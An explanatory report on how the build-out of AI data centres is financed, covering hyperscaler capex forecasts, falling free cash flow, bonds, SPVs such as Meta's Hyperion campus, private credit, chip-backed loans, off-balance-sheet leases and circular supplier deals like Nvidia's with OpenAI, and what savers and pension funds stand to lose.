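# Whether customers' revenue can pay for AI infrastructure, and what pensions and the wider economy stand to lose

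## What is being built, and what would count as paying for it?

Companies are building data centres, power supplies and computer chips to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants. A handful of very large technology companies order most of this infrastructure. Their yearly spending on buildings and equipment rose from $154 billion in 2023 to $416 billion in 2025 and about $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. These companies used to cover such spending from their own earnings, but they now also borrow, partly from pension savings. Savers therefore also have a stake in whether AI users will pay enough to cover the costs.

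In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) priced a typical campus for training AI models. It holds about 1,170 racks of chips and draws 200 megawatts, about as much as 170,000 American households use. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the extra power equipment $0.4 billion. Many existing data centres would need extensive refitting to do this work, because a rack of AI chips draws well over 100 kilowatts, while a rack of ordinary servers often draws 5 to 10.

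### Who pays whom

Nvidia designs the best-known AI processors, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make the memory chips used with the processors. The chip makers' biggest customers are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Smaller cloud companies, called "neoclouds", buy the same chips and rent them out.

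Next in the chain are AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most advanced models and sell access to them. Labs rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, partly because they lack credit. In an earlier draft of his paper, from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh pointed out that many of them had no public credit rating and could not have financed large sites alone, so they in effect relied on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness as well as their machines. Application sellers pay the labs to use a model and build it into a product, such as a program that checks contracts. The final customer, in this case a law firm, pays for that program.

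Only the law firm's money comes from outside the industry. Payments at the earlier links are income for one AI company and a cost for another, so adding them all up would count the same dollar several times. The whole chain ultimately depends on end-customer revenue, meaning the money that businesses, consumers, governments and advertisers outside the chain pay for AI. That revenue also arrives more slowly than the money is spent, since the cloud company buys its chips up front and the law firm pays by the month.

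*Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), divides the industry into computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. It finds that the big listed American firms now work in three or four of these layers on average, up from two in the early 2000s. Alphabet, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and uses them in its own search engine. When AI improves an advertisement on Google or Facebook, the resulting revenue is recorded as advertising, which makes the return on AI spending hard to measure, even for someone with the full accounts.

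### How much the companies are spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Published totals for AI capex differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because the forecasters follow different firms. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told investors in late October. Van Nieuwerburgh's total also includes Oracle. *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (Telecompaper) reports the October forecast from the market researcher TrendForce, which tracks nine companies, four of them Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings excludes the Chinese firms and includes SpaceX, according to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026).

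Estimates also differ in what they include. The data firm FactSet included finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) and customer prepayments in its July estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Dell'Oro Group's figure, reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026), covers only spending on data centres, but for the whole world.

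| Forecast | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance, October (Fitzgerald) | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | About $1 trillion "seems likely" |
| Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | About $1.1 trillion |
| FactSet, July (EconoTimes) | Hyperscalers, with finance leases and prepayments | Near $800 billion | – |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | The four plus Oracle | Over $800 billion | – |
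| TrendForce, October (Telecompaper) | Nine firms, four of them Chinese | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
| Dell'Oro, June (IEEE ComSoc) | Data centres worldwide | Over $1 trillion | – |
| S&P, August (Gibson) | The four plus Oracle and SpaceX | – | Over $1.3 trillion |

The company guidance is the firmest of these, because it comes from the managers who sign the orders and they gave it ten months into the year. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Together the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft had trimmed its forecast by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes that to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so the cut doesn't suggest that Microsoft wants to build less. The companies have given no figures for 2027, but Google expects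 capex to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more".

Even capex guidance leaves out some of the spending. Meta holds a 20% share of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Outside investors put up the rest of the money, so their share never enters Meta's capex. Meta will start paying rent on the projects in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and a further $152 billion of obligations that included leases that had not yet begun. Little of this has appeared in its capex so far.

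The totals also overstate what the world is getting, because part of their growth is inflation. TrendForce (2026) raised its spending forecast for the same nine companies from $830 billion in May to $957 billion in October, and it attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned spending to more expensive components. It later raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, mainly for reasons that add no chips to data centres: higher prices for complete machines, shortages of parts and suppliers who wanted payment in advance, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

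Memory is the extreme case. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects memory to take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 68% figure is hard to believe as it stands, because Alphabet says that servers and networking equipment of every kind made up about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter, and memory is only one part of a server. Still, it is fairly clear that a growing share of each dollar is going to memory makers through higher prices, and customers will have to repay that dollar whether or not it bought more computing.

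### Larger than the railways?

Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of AI investment in the United States between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year), a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, motorways or telecommunications took. In the paper's March draft, railways averaged 2.4% of GDP from 1865 to 1890, electrification 1.1% from 1905 to 1925, the interstate highways 1.6% from 1956 to 1973, and telecoms and fibre 0.8% from 1996 to 2003. The Wall Street Journal's September report on the paper gave slightly different figures, 2.2% for railways and 1.1% for the internet build-out, but AI's share is the largest in both sets.

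The comparison still needs some care, because the 3.6% is a forecast average over eight years, most of which have not happened yet. Henderson (2026), in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*, wrongly treats it as the share that data centres have already reached. The five largest builders will spend about $800 billion in 2026, which is about 2.5% of annual American output of roughly $32 trillion, and some of that money goes abroad. As recently as March, the forecast was 2.8%. It rose because the calculation now includes more planned capacity, while the estimated cost of a campus stayed the same. If developers cancel many of those plans, AI's share of output could end up close to that of the railways rather than above it.

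Frost and colleagues use a wider definition and put "AI-related investment" at 4.9% of American GDP in 2025. The five big builders spent a little over $400 billion that year, or less than 1.5% of GDP, so the wider definition must include a great deal besides data centres.

### How a company can report a profit while its cash runs down

Accountants spread the price of a data centre over its useful life, the number of years they expect it to earn revenue, and call the yearly portion depreciation. Profit is revenue minus running costs, depreciation, interest and tax, though the last two are left out here to keep the sums short. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, so it counts the data centre's full price when the company pays it.

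Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion. Following Alphabet's accounts, 65% goes on servers and networking, written off over six years, and 35% on the building, whose parts Alphabet writes off over seven to 40 years. This example uses 20 years for the whole building. Annual depreciation is then $6.5 billion divided by six, plus $3.5 billion divided by 20, or about $1.26 billion. If customers pay $3 billion a year and electricity, staff and repairs cost $1 billion, the centre brings in $2 billion of cash a year and makes a profit of $0.74 billion after depreciation. Suppose also that the company builds one such centre every year, and each opens the year after the company pays for it.

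| Year | Centres open | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | −8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 | −6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 10 | −4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 3.0 |

*Billions of dollars.*

After five years the company has legitimately reported $7.4 billion of profit while paying out $30 billion more than it took in. Interest at 6% on the shortfall would use up most of the early profit. The shortfall closes in year six if the company keeps building at the same pace, but stays open if it builds faster each year, as the hyperscalers are doing.

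The companies' accounts have begun to show the same pattern as the table. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes how Microsoft's strong cash flow set it apart from rivals that were turning to the capital markets. In August, however, S&P expected all six companies on its list, including Microsoft, to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P based that date on the assumption that revenue would grow faster and capex more slowly from 2028.

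### Three meanings of "paying for it"

People who argue about whether AI spending will pay off are often arguing about different things. One is whether the companies can keep paying their bills, which depends on their cash, their other businesses and their lenders' patience. Amazon's management was addressing only this question when it told analysts in October, "We can fund this plan". A company with a profitable shop or search engine can cover losses on its data centres for years, but one without such a business can run out of money even if its data centres would eventually have paid off.

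A harder test is whether the investment earns its cost of capital, meaning the return that lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere for the same risk. A company can report a profit and still fail this test. Suppose the servers in the $10 billion centre earn for exactly six years, and the building then sells for its value in the accounts. With $3 billion a year from customers, the owner makes a return of about 10% a year. With a sixth less revenue, $2.5 billion, the centre still reports a profit of about $0.24 billion every year, but the return falls by about two-thirds, to about 3.5%, which is probably less than the company pays on its own bonds. End-customer revenue bears more directly on this test than on the others, but companies publish the least information about it.

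Whether share prices are justified is a separate question, because they depend on the profits investors expect. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and investors value it at $400 billion because they expect its profit to quadruple. If its profit only doubles, to $20 billion, and investors become less hopeful and will pay only 15 times earnings, the company is worth $300 billion. Anyone who bought shares at the earlier price has lost a quarter of their money, even though the company's data centres may have earned a good return.

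Investors can also lose money on a technology that works. In 1873 the bank of the financier Jay Cooke failed, more than a hundred American railways went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, as Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*. Passengers and farmers went on using the lines. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, warned that a glut could leave some data centres uneconomic and some of their owners bankrupt, in a note quoted in Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025). In a glut, too many builders compete for the same customers, prices fall towards the cost of electricity and staff, and users get most of the benefit. Someone who buys a bankrupt data centre for a third of what it cost to build can make a profit at those prices, but the investors who paid for its construction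 cannot.

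## How does savers' money reach data centres?

Savers have paid for data centres for years through index funds that hold Alphabet or Amazon shares. These companies bought buildings and chips with profits they could have paid out to shareholders. They now also draw on pension savings through bonds, leases and private funds, so the same saver's money can reach the same data centre by several routes, each with different risks.

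### The gap between cash and spending

Arete Research, a London firm that analyses technology shares, expects capital spending to take nearly all the operating cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2026. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Arete also expects the four to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate in cash. Most of that shortfall has yet to happen.

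The companies' October results fit the forecast for 2026. The free cash flow figures in the table come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, and Amazon's other two figures come from *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026).

| Company | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 77.3 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
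| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | – | – | +18.6 |
| All four | – | – | −26.1 |

*Third quarter of 2026, billions of dollars. Amazon's own measure of free cash flow adds back some property sales and incentives, so its row does not subtract exactly.*

Some of this was bad luck or timing. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter and built up stocks of its own AI chips, which it now sells to other companies. Late deliveries from suppliers made Microsoft's surplus larger. But the last quarter of the year will probably be worse. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, so their guidance implies another $205–225 billion by the end of December. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet alone needs to spend $63–73 billion to meet its plan.

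At the third quarter's pace, the four would fall about $235 billion short between October 2026 and the end of 2028. Arete's $600 billion would require a much wider gap, which is possible with capex heading for $1 trillion in 2027. But Arete's spending total looks too low, because the companies' plans for 2026 and likely spending in 2027 already come to over $1.7 trillion, which would leave almost nothing for 2028. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) forecasts that the hyperscalers' free cash flow will bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. If 2027 is the worst year, the shortfall from 2026 to 2028 must be less than $600 billion. Brill manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt, but S&P also expects a recovery in 2029.

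A company in this position can build less, spend its savings or raise money. So far the hyperscalers have mostly raised money. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis studied ten large American technology companies from 2018 to early 2026 and found that data centre builders relied more on debt as their investment approached their operating cash flow. Chip makers were still paying for their own expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

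The debt is still small beside the companies' earnings. Brill calculates that since the end of 2024, hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion and their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by $323 billion. On those figures, the extra earnings could repay the extra debt in little more than a year. However, these earnings are counted before depreciation, which rises with every new data centre, and the companies are already spending the extra cash on more data centres.

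### Where the outside money comes from

The table shows the main channels. Investment-grade bonds are bonds that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate company set up to own an asset and borrow against it. Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of by banks or through public bond markets.

| Channel | Who supplies the money | What stands behind it | Who loses first |
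|---|---|---|---|
| Retained profits | Existing shareholders | Nothing | Shareholders |
| New shares and flotations | Share funds, pension funds, venture capital funds | Nothing | Old and new shareholders together |
| Investment-grade bonds | Insurers, pension funds, bond funds | The whole company's earnings | Shareholders, then bondholders |
| SPVs | Bond investors, private funds | The data centre, its rent and often a guarantee | The SPV's owners and any guarantor |
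| Private credit | Funds that invest for pension funds, insurers and wealthy people | The borrower's buildings, equipment and contracts | The borrower's owners |
| Loans secured on chips | Private funds, banks | The chips and the contracts to rent them out | The borrower's owners, then any guarantor |
| Leases | A landlord and its lenders | The tenant's promise to pay rent | The landlord's owners |

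The channels overlap. A private credit fund can lend to an SPV that a hyperscaler has set up, and a landlord can use a lease to get a bank loan.

### Shareholders

When an index fund buys Alphabet shares on the stock exchange, its money goes to whoever sold them, not to Alphabet. Shareholders pay for data centres only when a company keeps profits it could have paid out, or when it sells new shares.

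In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of bond, by Rijo's count. That was more than four times its cash shortfall for the quarter, so it was also raising money for later bills. Meta has announced no share sale, but it is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening the control of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. It is in no hurry to raise more because it holds over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips (2026) in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*.

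Selling shares is the safest way for a company to raise money because it never has to repay it, but existing shareholders are left with a smaller portion of the profits. If a company with 100 shares sells five more, someone who owns one share is entitled to about 0.95% of all future profits instead of 1%. That person gains only if the new data centres raise the company's profits by more than 5%.

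AI labs and younger companies rely more on selling shares because few of them can borrow cheaply. They sell first to venture capital funds, which back young companies, and later perhaps to the public in a flotation. AI accounts for 87% of venture capital funding this year, according to figures from the investment firm Apollo Global Management cited in 赵's *如何回避AI？*, a Chinese report on pension and sovereign funds. A flotation lets early investors sell their shares. It also brings in savers who never chose the company, because index funds have to buy its shares once it joins the index they follow.

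### Bonds that outlast the chips

Hyperscalers have borrowed about $229 billion in the bond market this year, based on Brill's figures for each company. Amazon sold $63 billion of dollar bonds and about $36 billion in other currencies. Alphabet sold $45 billion of dollar bonds and about $35 billion in other currencies. Meta and Oracle sold $25 billion each, and Microsoft sold none.

Wider counts give larger totals. Hyperscalers and data centre developers had sold almost $368 billion of bonds by late October, over six times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). They accounted for about a third of the growth in bond sales worldwide. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, puts debt sales tied to "advanced computing" at over $680 billion by October. That total includes some private securities traded among large institutions but excludes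 other private loans, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Fed also estimates that over $1.1 trillion of such public debt is outstanding, so more than half of it is probably less than a year old.

Forecasters disagree about how much of the bond market this represents. Apollo estimates nearly half of new investment-grade bonds in 2026, a figure 赵 took from a Bloomberg report in September. The Fed's figure is about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed left banks and other financial companies out of its total, which should have made AI's share larger, so Apollo must be counting many more borrowers as AI-related. The Fed's figure is probably the better guide to new AI debt for a saver in a general bond fund, but it excludes banks' bonds, and the fund also holds many older bonds.

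These bonds usually give lenders a claim on the whole company, so if a data centre fails, Alphabet still owes the interest and can pay it from search advertising. Bondholders lose money on missed payments only if the entire company gets into trouble, by which time shareholders will have lost most of theirs. Because this risk is low, lenders earn little extra interest. In late November, by Brill's figures, investment-grade companies in general were paying less than 0.8 percentage points a year more than the American government. Bondholders get the same interest even if AI turns out to be hugely profitable.

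Some of the bonds have very long lives. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in February, according to *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026). Alphabet writes its servers off over six years, so it could replace them 16 times before it repays the bond. Buyers of such a bond are therefore betting on the company for a century, and the chips it buys with their money hardly matter. The final repayment adds almost nothing to the bond's value today, because at an interest rate of 6%, $100 due in a hundred years is now worth about 30 cents.

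Insurers and pension funds buy long bonds because they have promised to make payments decades from now. Suppose a pension fund owes $100 million in 30 years. If it can earn 5% a year, it needs $23 million today. If interest rates fall to 4%, it needs $31 million. A 30-year bond that pays everything at the end would rise in value by the same proportion, so a fund that owned one would still have enough. Long bonds were fairly scarce at the beginning of 2026, according to Brill, until technology companies and companies borrowing for takeovers sold more of them. Yields were also higher than for most of the past decade.

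The match protects a fund against changes in general interest rates, but not against investors losing confidence in Alphabet, because the bond would then fall in value while the pensions the fund owes stayed the same.

### Inside one special-purpose vehicle

Meta is building a very large data centre campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 it agreed to share ownership with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a New York investment firm. Hyperion is one of the Louisiana and Texas projects in which Meta keeps a 20% share.

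Blue Owl's funds own the other 80% of the joint venture. The buildings and their long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash at the start. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings and received about $3 billion. Most of the money on Blue Owl's side is debt, which an SPV sold privately to Pimco, a large bond manager, and other bond investors. Pimco invests for pension funds and ordinary savers, among others.

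Meta will rent the whole campus on an initial four-year lease, which it can extend. Such a short lease would normally worry a lender, because repaying $27 billion takes far longer than four years and few other tenants could fill a campus of this size. Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference up to a limit.

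Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta guarantees the campus a value of $20 billion, its payment is capped at $6 billion, and the SPV still owes $18 billion when Meta leaves. If the campus sells for $15 billion, Meta pays $5 billion, the lenders get their $18 billion and the owners share $2 billion. If it sells for $12 billion, Meta pays the full $6 billion, the lenders still recover everything and the owners get nothing. If it sells for $8 billion, the owners again get nothing and the lenders lose $4 billion. *Your Retirement Savings Are Fueling the AI Bubble* (Palladino 2026) quotes S&P asking whether losses on such deals would fall on the operator, the sponsor or the guarantor. Here that depends on how far the price falls. Meta takes part of the first loss through its guarantee and 20% of the owners' loss through its stake.

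Little of this appears as debt in Meta's accounts. They show the 20% stake as an investment but leave out the buildings and the SPV's bonds, because Meta does not treat the venture as a company it controls. The lease will become a liability when it begins, but Meta needs to count only the rent for the years it is reasonably certain to stay. A guarantee of this kind adds to the lease liability only the amount Meta will probably have to pay. Meta still has to buy the computers for the buildings, and that spending does count as capex.

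Meta could have sold $27 billion of its own bonds, probably at a lower interest rate, since lenders usually charge an SPV more than they charge its tenant. In return for the higher rate, Meta gets the option to leave after four years and keeps the debt out of the ratios that investors and rating agencies use to judge it. Rating agencies know this, and Gibson reports that S&P finds the hyperscalers' credit harder to analyse as they make more use of joint ventures, SPVs and residual value guarantees.

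### Landlords, private lenders and loans against chips

Most leases are simpler than Meta's. A developer plans a data centre and persuades a hyperscaler to sign a long lease before construction begins. The developer may have a weak credit rating or none, but lenders can rely on the hyperscaler's ability to pay the rent. Companies with strong credit can therefore support weaker projects with no immediate effect on their own balance sheets. The Fed examined these arrangements in its November *Financial Stability Report* (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

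If the developer goes bankrupt, its owners lose their money first, and its lenders take over a building with a good tenant. If the tenant no longer needs the building, it still owes rent until the lease ends. Lenders face the most risk when the lease is shorter than the loan, or when the developer runs out of money before the building is ready and the tenant can cancel the lease. Lenders are aware of these risks, and Brill finds that they now want faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, and prefer finished data centres to building sites.

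The riskier layers of this debt go to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private credit funds and business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses and often sell their shares to the public). A private credit fund typically raises money from pension funds and insurers, lends it to individual borrowers and keeps each loan until the borrower repays. Because the loans have no daily market price, the fund's results look steady, but its investors may not learn for months that a borrower is in trouble.

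Loans secured on chips work the same way, but the collateral loses value much faster. A neocloud typically puts the chips and its customers' contracts into a separate company, which uses the customers' payments to repay the loan. Suppose the chips cost $1 billion and a fund lends $800 million of that, to be repaid in equal instalments over five years. After two years the company still owes $480 million. If the chips have lost a third of their value each year, they are now worth about $444 million. The lender could therefore lose about $36 million if the customers stopped paying and it had to sell the chips. The neocloud's owners would already have lost the $200 million they put in.

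Chip makers often cover some of this risk. They guarantee what the chips will be worth later, so that AI companies can borrow to buy them, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report. In its example, a guarantee of $500 million would protect the lender in full and cost the chip maker $56 million. The chip maker would probably have to pay many such guarantees at once, because a fall in demand for AI would lower the price of all its used chips. It would also be selling fewer new chips then.

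Private equity firms own many of the developers, and the largest of these firms also run private credit funds. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group that favours tighter regulation, estimates that private equity accounts for 25–30% of data centre financing, according to Palladino. Other published figures are far higher. *Private equity cash fuels data center buildout* (2026), by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, reports S&P's finding that private equity supplied $45.7 billion of the $63.4 billion invested in American data centres in 2025, or 72%. An older memo by Americans for Financial Reform put private equity's share at 80–90% of the value of deals since 2022.

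These figures can all be right, because they measure different things. The hyperscalers spent $416 billion on capex in 2025, so S&P's $63 billion total must leave out most of what they built for themselves. That total probably covers purchases of data centres and of stakes in the companies that run them, a market that private equity dominates. Private equity's share of all the money going into data centres is much smaller, and 25–30% is the more useful estimate for savers who want to know who pays for construction.

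### Promises that do not count as debt

Leases and guarantees of this kind have grown faster than the companies' debt. Lichtenberg reports that, by the Fed's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had signed over $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun by mid-2026. They had also committed to over $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer pays for chips, power or computing whether or not it uses them. Their ordinary debt was roughly $800 billion.

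Real Investment Advice, an investment adviser's blog, breaks down two of the totals. Microsoft had $196.6 billion of leases yet to begin, $110 billion of purchase commitments and about $32 billion of construction commitments. Amazon had about $106 billion of leases and $104 billion of purchase commitments. The blog's total for five hyperscalers is $1.65 trillion, but some of the figures behind it must come from older accounts, because Alphabet's total alone had reached almost $1.1 trillion by the end of September. The Bank of England's estimate of just over $4 trillion for the hyperscalers includes their debt, so it is close to the Fed's figures.

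Adding the $3 trillion to the companies' debt or planned capex would be a mistake. The Fed added up future payments without discounting them to today's value. At an interest rate of 5%, rent of $10 billion a year for 15 years adds up to $150 billion but is worth about $104 billion today. The total also includes guarantees at their maximum value, although the companies will pay nothing on many of them if data centres and chips hold their value. When Alphabet takes delivery of servers it has promised to buy, the payment will become capex, so adding the promises to capex forecasts counts those servers twice. The total may already count some equipment twice, if Alphabet has promised to buy chips from Broadcom and Broadcom has promised to buy the parts.

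Still, these promises make it much harder for the companies to pull back from AI. A hyperscaler that loses faith in AI can stop ordering new data centres within a few months, which will reduce its capex, but it will still have to pay rent and buy under its take-or-pay contracts for years. Forecasts in which free cash flow recovers as soon as capex slows may therefore be too optimistic.

### One saver's $100

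Suppose a saver's pension account holds $60 in an index fund, $30 in a bond fund and $10 in a private fund. Meta rents a campus from an SPV on terms like Hyperion's. The index fund has 3% of its money in Meta shares, the bond fund has 1% in Meta's own bonds and the private fund has 5% in the SPV. These percentages are invented to keep the sums simple.

The index fund used $1.80 of the saver's money to buy Meta shares from another investor. None of that $1.80 reached the campus, but the saver now owns part of the profits that Meta spends on computers for the campus. The bond fund lent Meta 30 cents by buying new bonds, and Meta spent the money on more computers. The private fund's 50 cents went to the builders for concrete, transformers and cooling. In all, $2.60 of the saver's money depends on Meta or its campus, through three funds that look quite different on a pension statement.

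Now suppose that customers pay less for AI than Meta hoped, and Meta leaves the campus after four years. Meta's shares fall by 30%, which costs the saver 54 cents. Its bonds fall by 5%, which costs the saver less than 2 cents, and Meta keeps paying the interest. The campus sells for so little that its owners get nothing, so the saver loses all 50 cents in the private fund. The saver loses just over $1 in total, about half of it from the private fund, which held only a tenth of the savings.

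If the private fund had lent to the SPV instead of owning part of it, Meta's guarantee might have repaid the fund in full. But Meta's shareholders would have paid for that guarantee, including the saver, who owns Meta shares through the index fund.

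## How much AI revenue is the industry paying itself?

Savers' money can pass through several AI companies before it reaches a builder or an electricity supplier. For example, a chip maker may buy shares in an AI lab, which may then spend the money on the chip maker's products. In circular financing like this, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from it. The supplier does sell real chips, but its accounts don't show how much of its revenue depended on its own money.

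Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires the supplier to invest in the customer. This definition leaves out some of the largest sums, because suppliers also use guarantees, purchase commitments and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price.

| Form | What the supplier does | Example | What the supplier can lose |
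|---|---|---|---|
| Shares for purchases | Buys shares in its customer | Nvidia and OpenAI | The value of the shares |
| Loan | Lends the customer the price of the goods | Lucent and Winstar, about 2000 | Whatever the customer fails to repay |
| Guarantee | Promises to cover a landlord's or lender's losses | Nvidia and OpenAI's Ohio site | Up to the agreed limit |
| Purchase commitment | Promises to buy the customer's services | Nvidia and the neoclouds | The cost of services it doesn't need |
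| Warrant | Gives the customer cheap shares as it buys more | AMD and OpenAI | Part of its shareholders' profits, even if all goes well |

### A $10 billion loop in the accounts

Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for a small stake in a lab. The lab spends all the money on the chip maker's products, which cost $2.5 billion to make.

| | Chip maker | Lab | If they were one company |
|---|---|---|---|
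| Revenue | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit on the sale | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in cash | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| New assets | Shares worth 10 | Chips worth 10 | Chips worth 2.5 |
| Money from outside customers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Billions of dollars, before tax and depreciation.*

If one company did all this, it would report spending $2.5 billion on machines for its own use, whereas two separate companies report $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of profit.

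The profit may still prove sound if customers pay the lab enough for its shares to hold their value, because the chip maker can sell those shares later. If the customers never come and the shares become worthless, the chip maker writes off $10 billion. Its net loss over the whole period is then $2.5 billion, the cost of making the chips, but it reported the $7.5 billion profit years before the write-off. Investors who valued the company at 20 times its earnings in the meantime, and expected that profit to recur every year, would have paid $150 billion for those expected profits.

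### What became of the big deals

Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in September 2025 for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt into use, Fortune (2025) reported. NeoFeed describes a plan for ten instalments of $10 billion, later replaced by a simpler purchase of OpenAI shares. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2026 that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says* (2026). By March he thought it was "probably not in the cards", and Nvidia had contributed $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026).

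Nvidia then began to offer its credit instead of cash. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that in July Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio and another $350 billion of finance for chips. In August it signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion. SB Energy, an affiliate of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI has taken a 20-year lease. In return for the guarantee, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the first half of the site and gets a stake in SB Energy.

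The guarantee works much like the one Meta gave at Hyperion. However, Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that it applies only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. Before Nvidia pays, SB Energy must look for another tenant at the same price and, if it finds none, try to sell. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but this promise is worth little because Nvidia would pay only because OpenAI could not meet its debts.

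SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. It sold bonds to raise $10 billion, which it sent to OpenAI on 1 October, according to the Korean blog post *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI will pay rent to SoftBank's affiliate, so some of the money may return to the group. The bond buyers are outside the AI industry, but SoftBank has to repay them whether or not anyone pays for AI.

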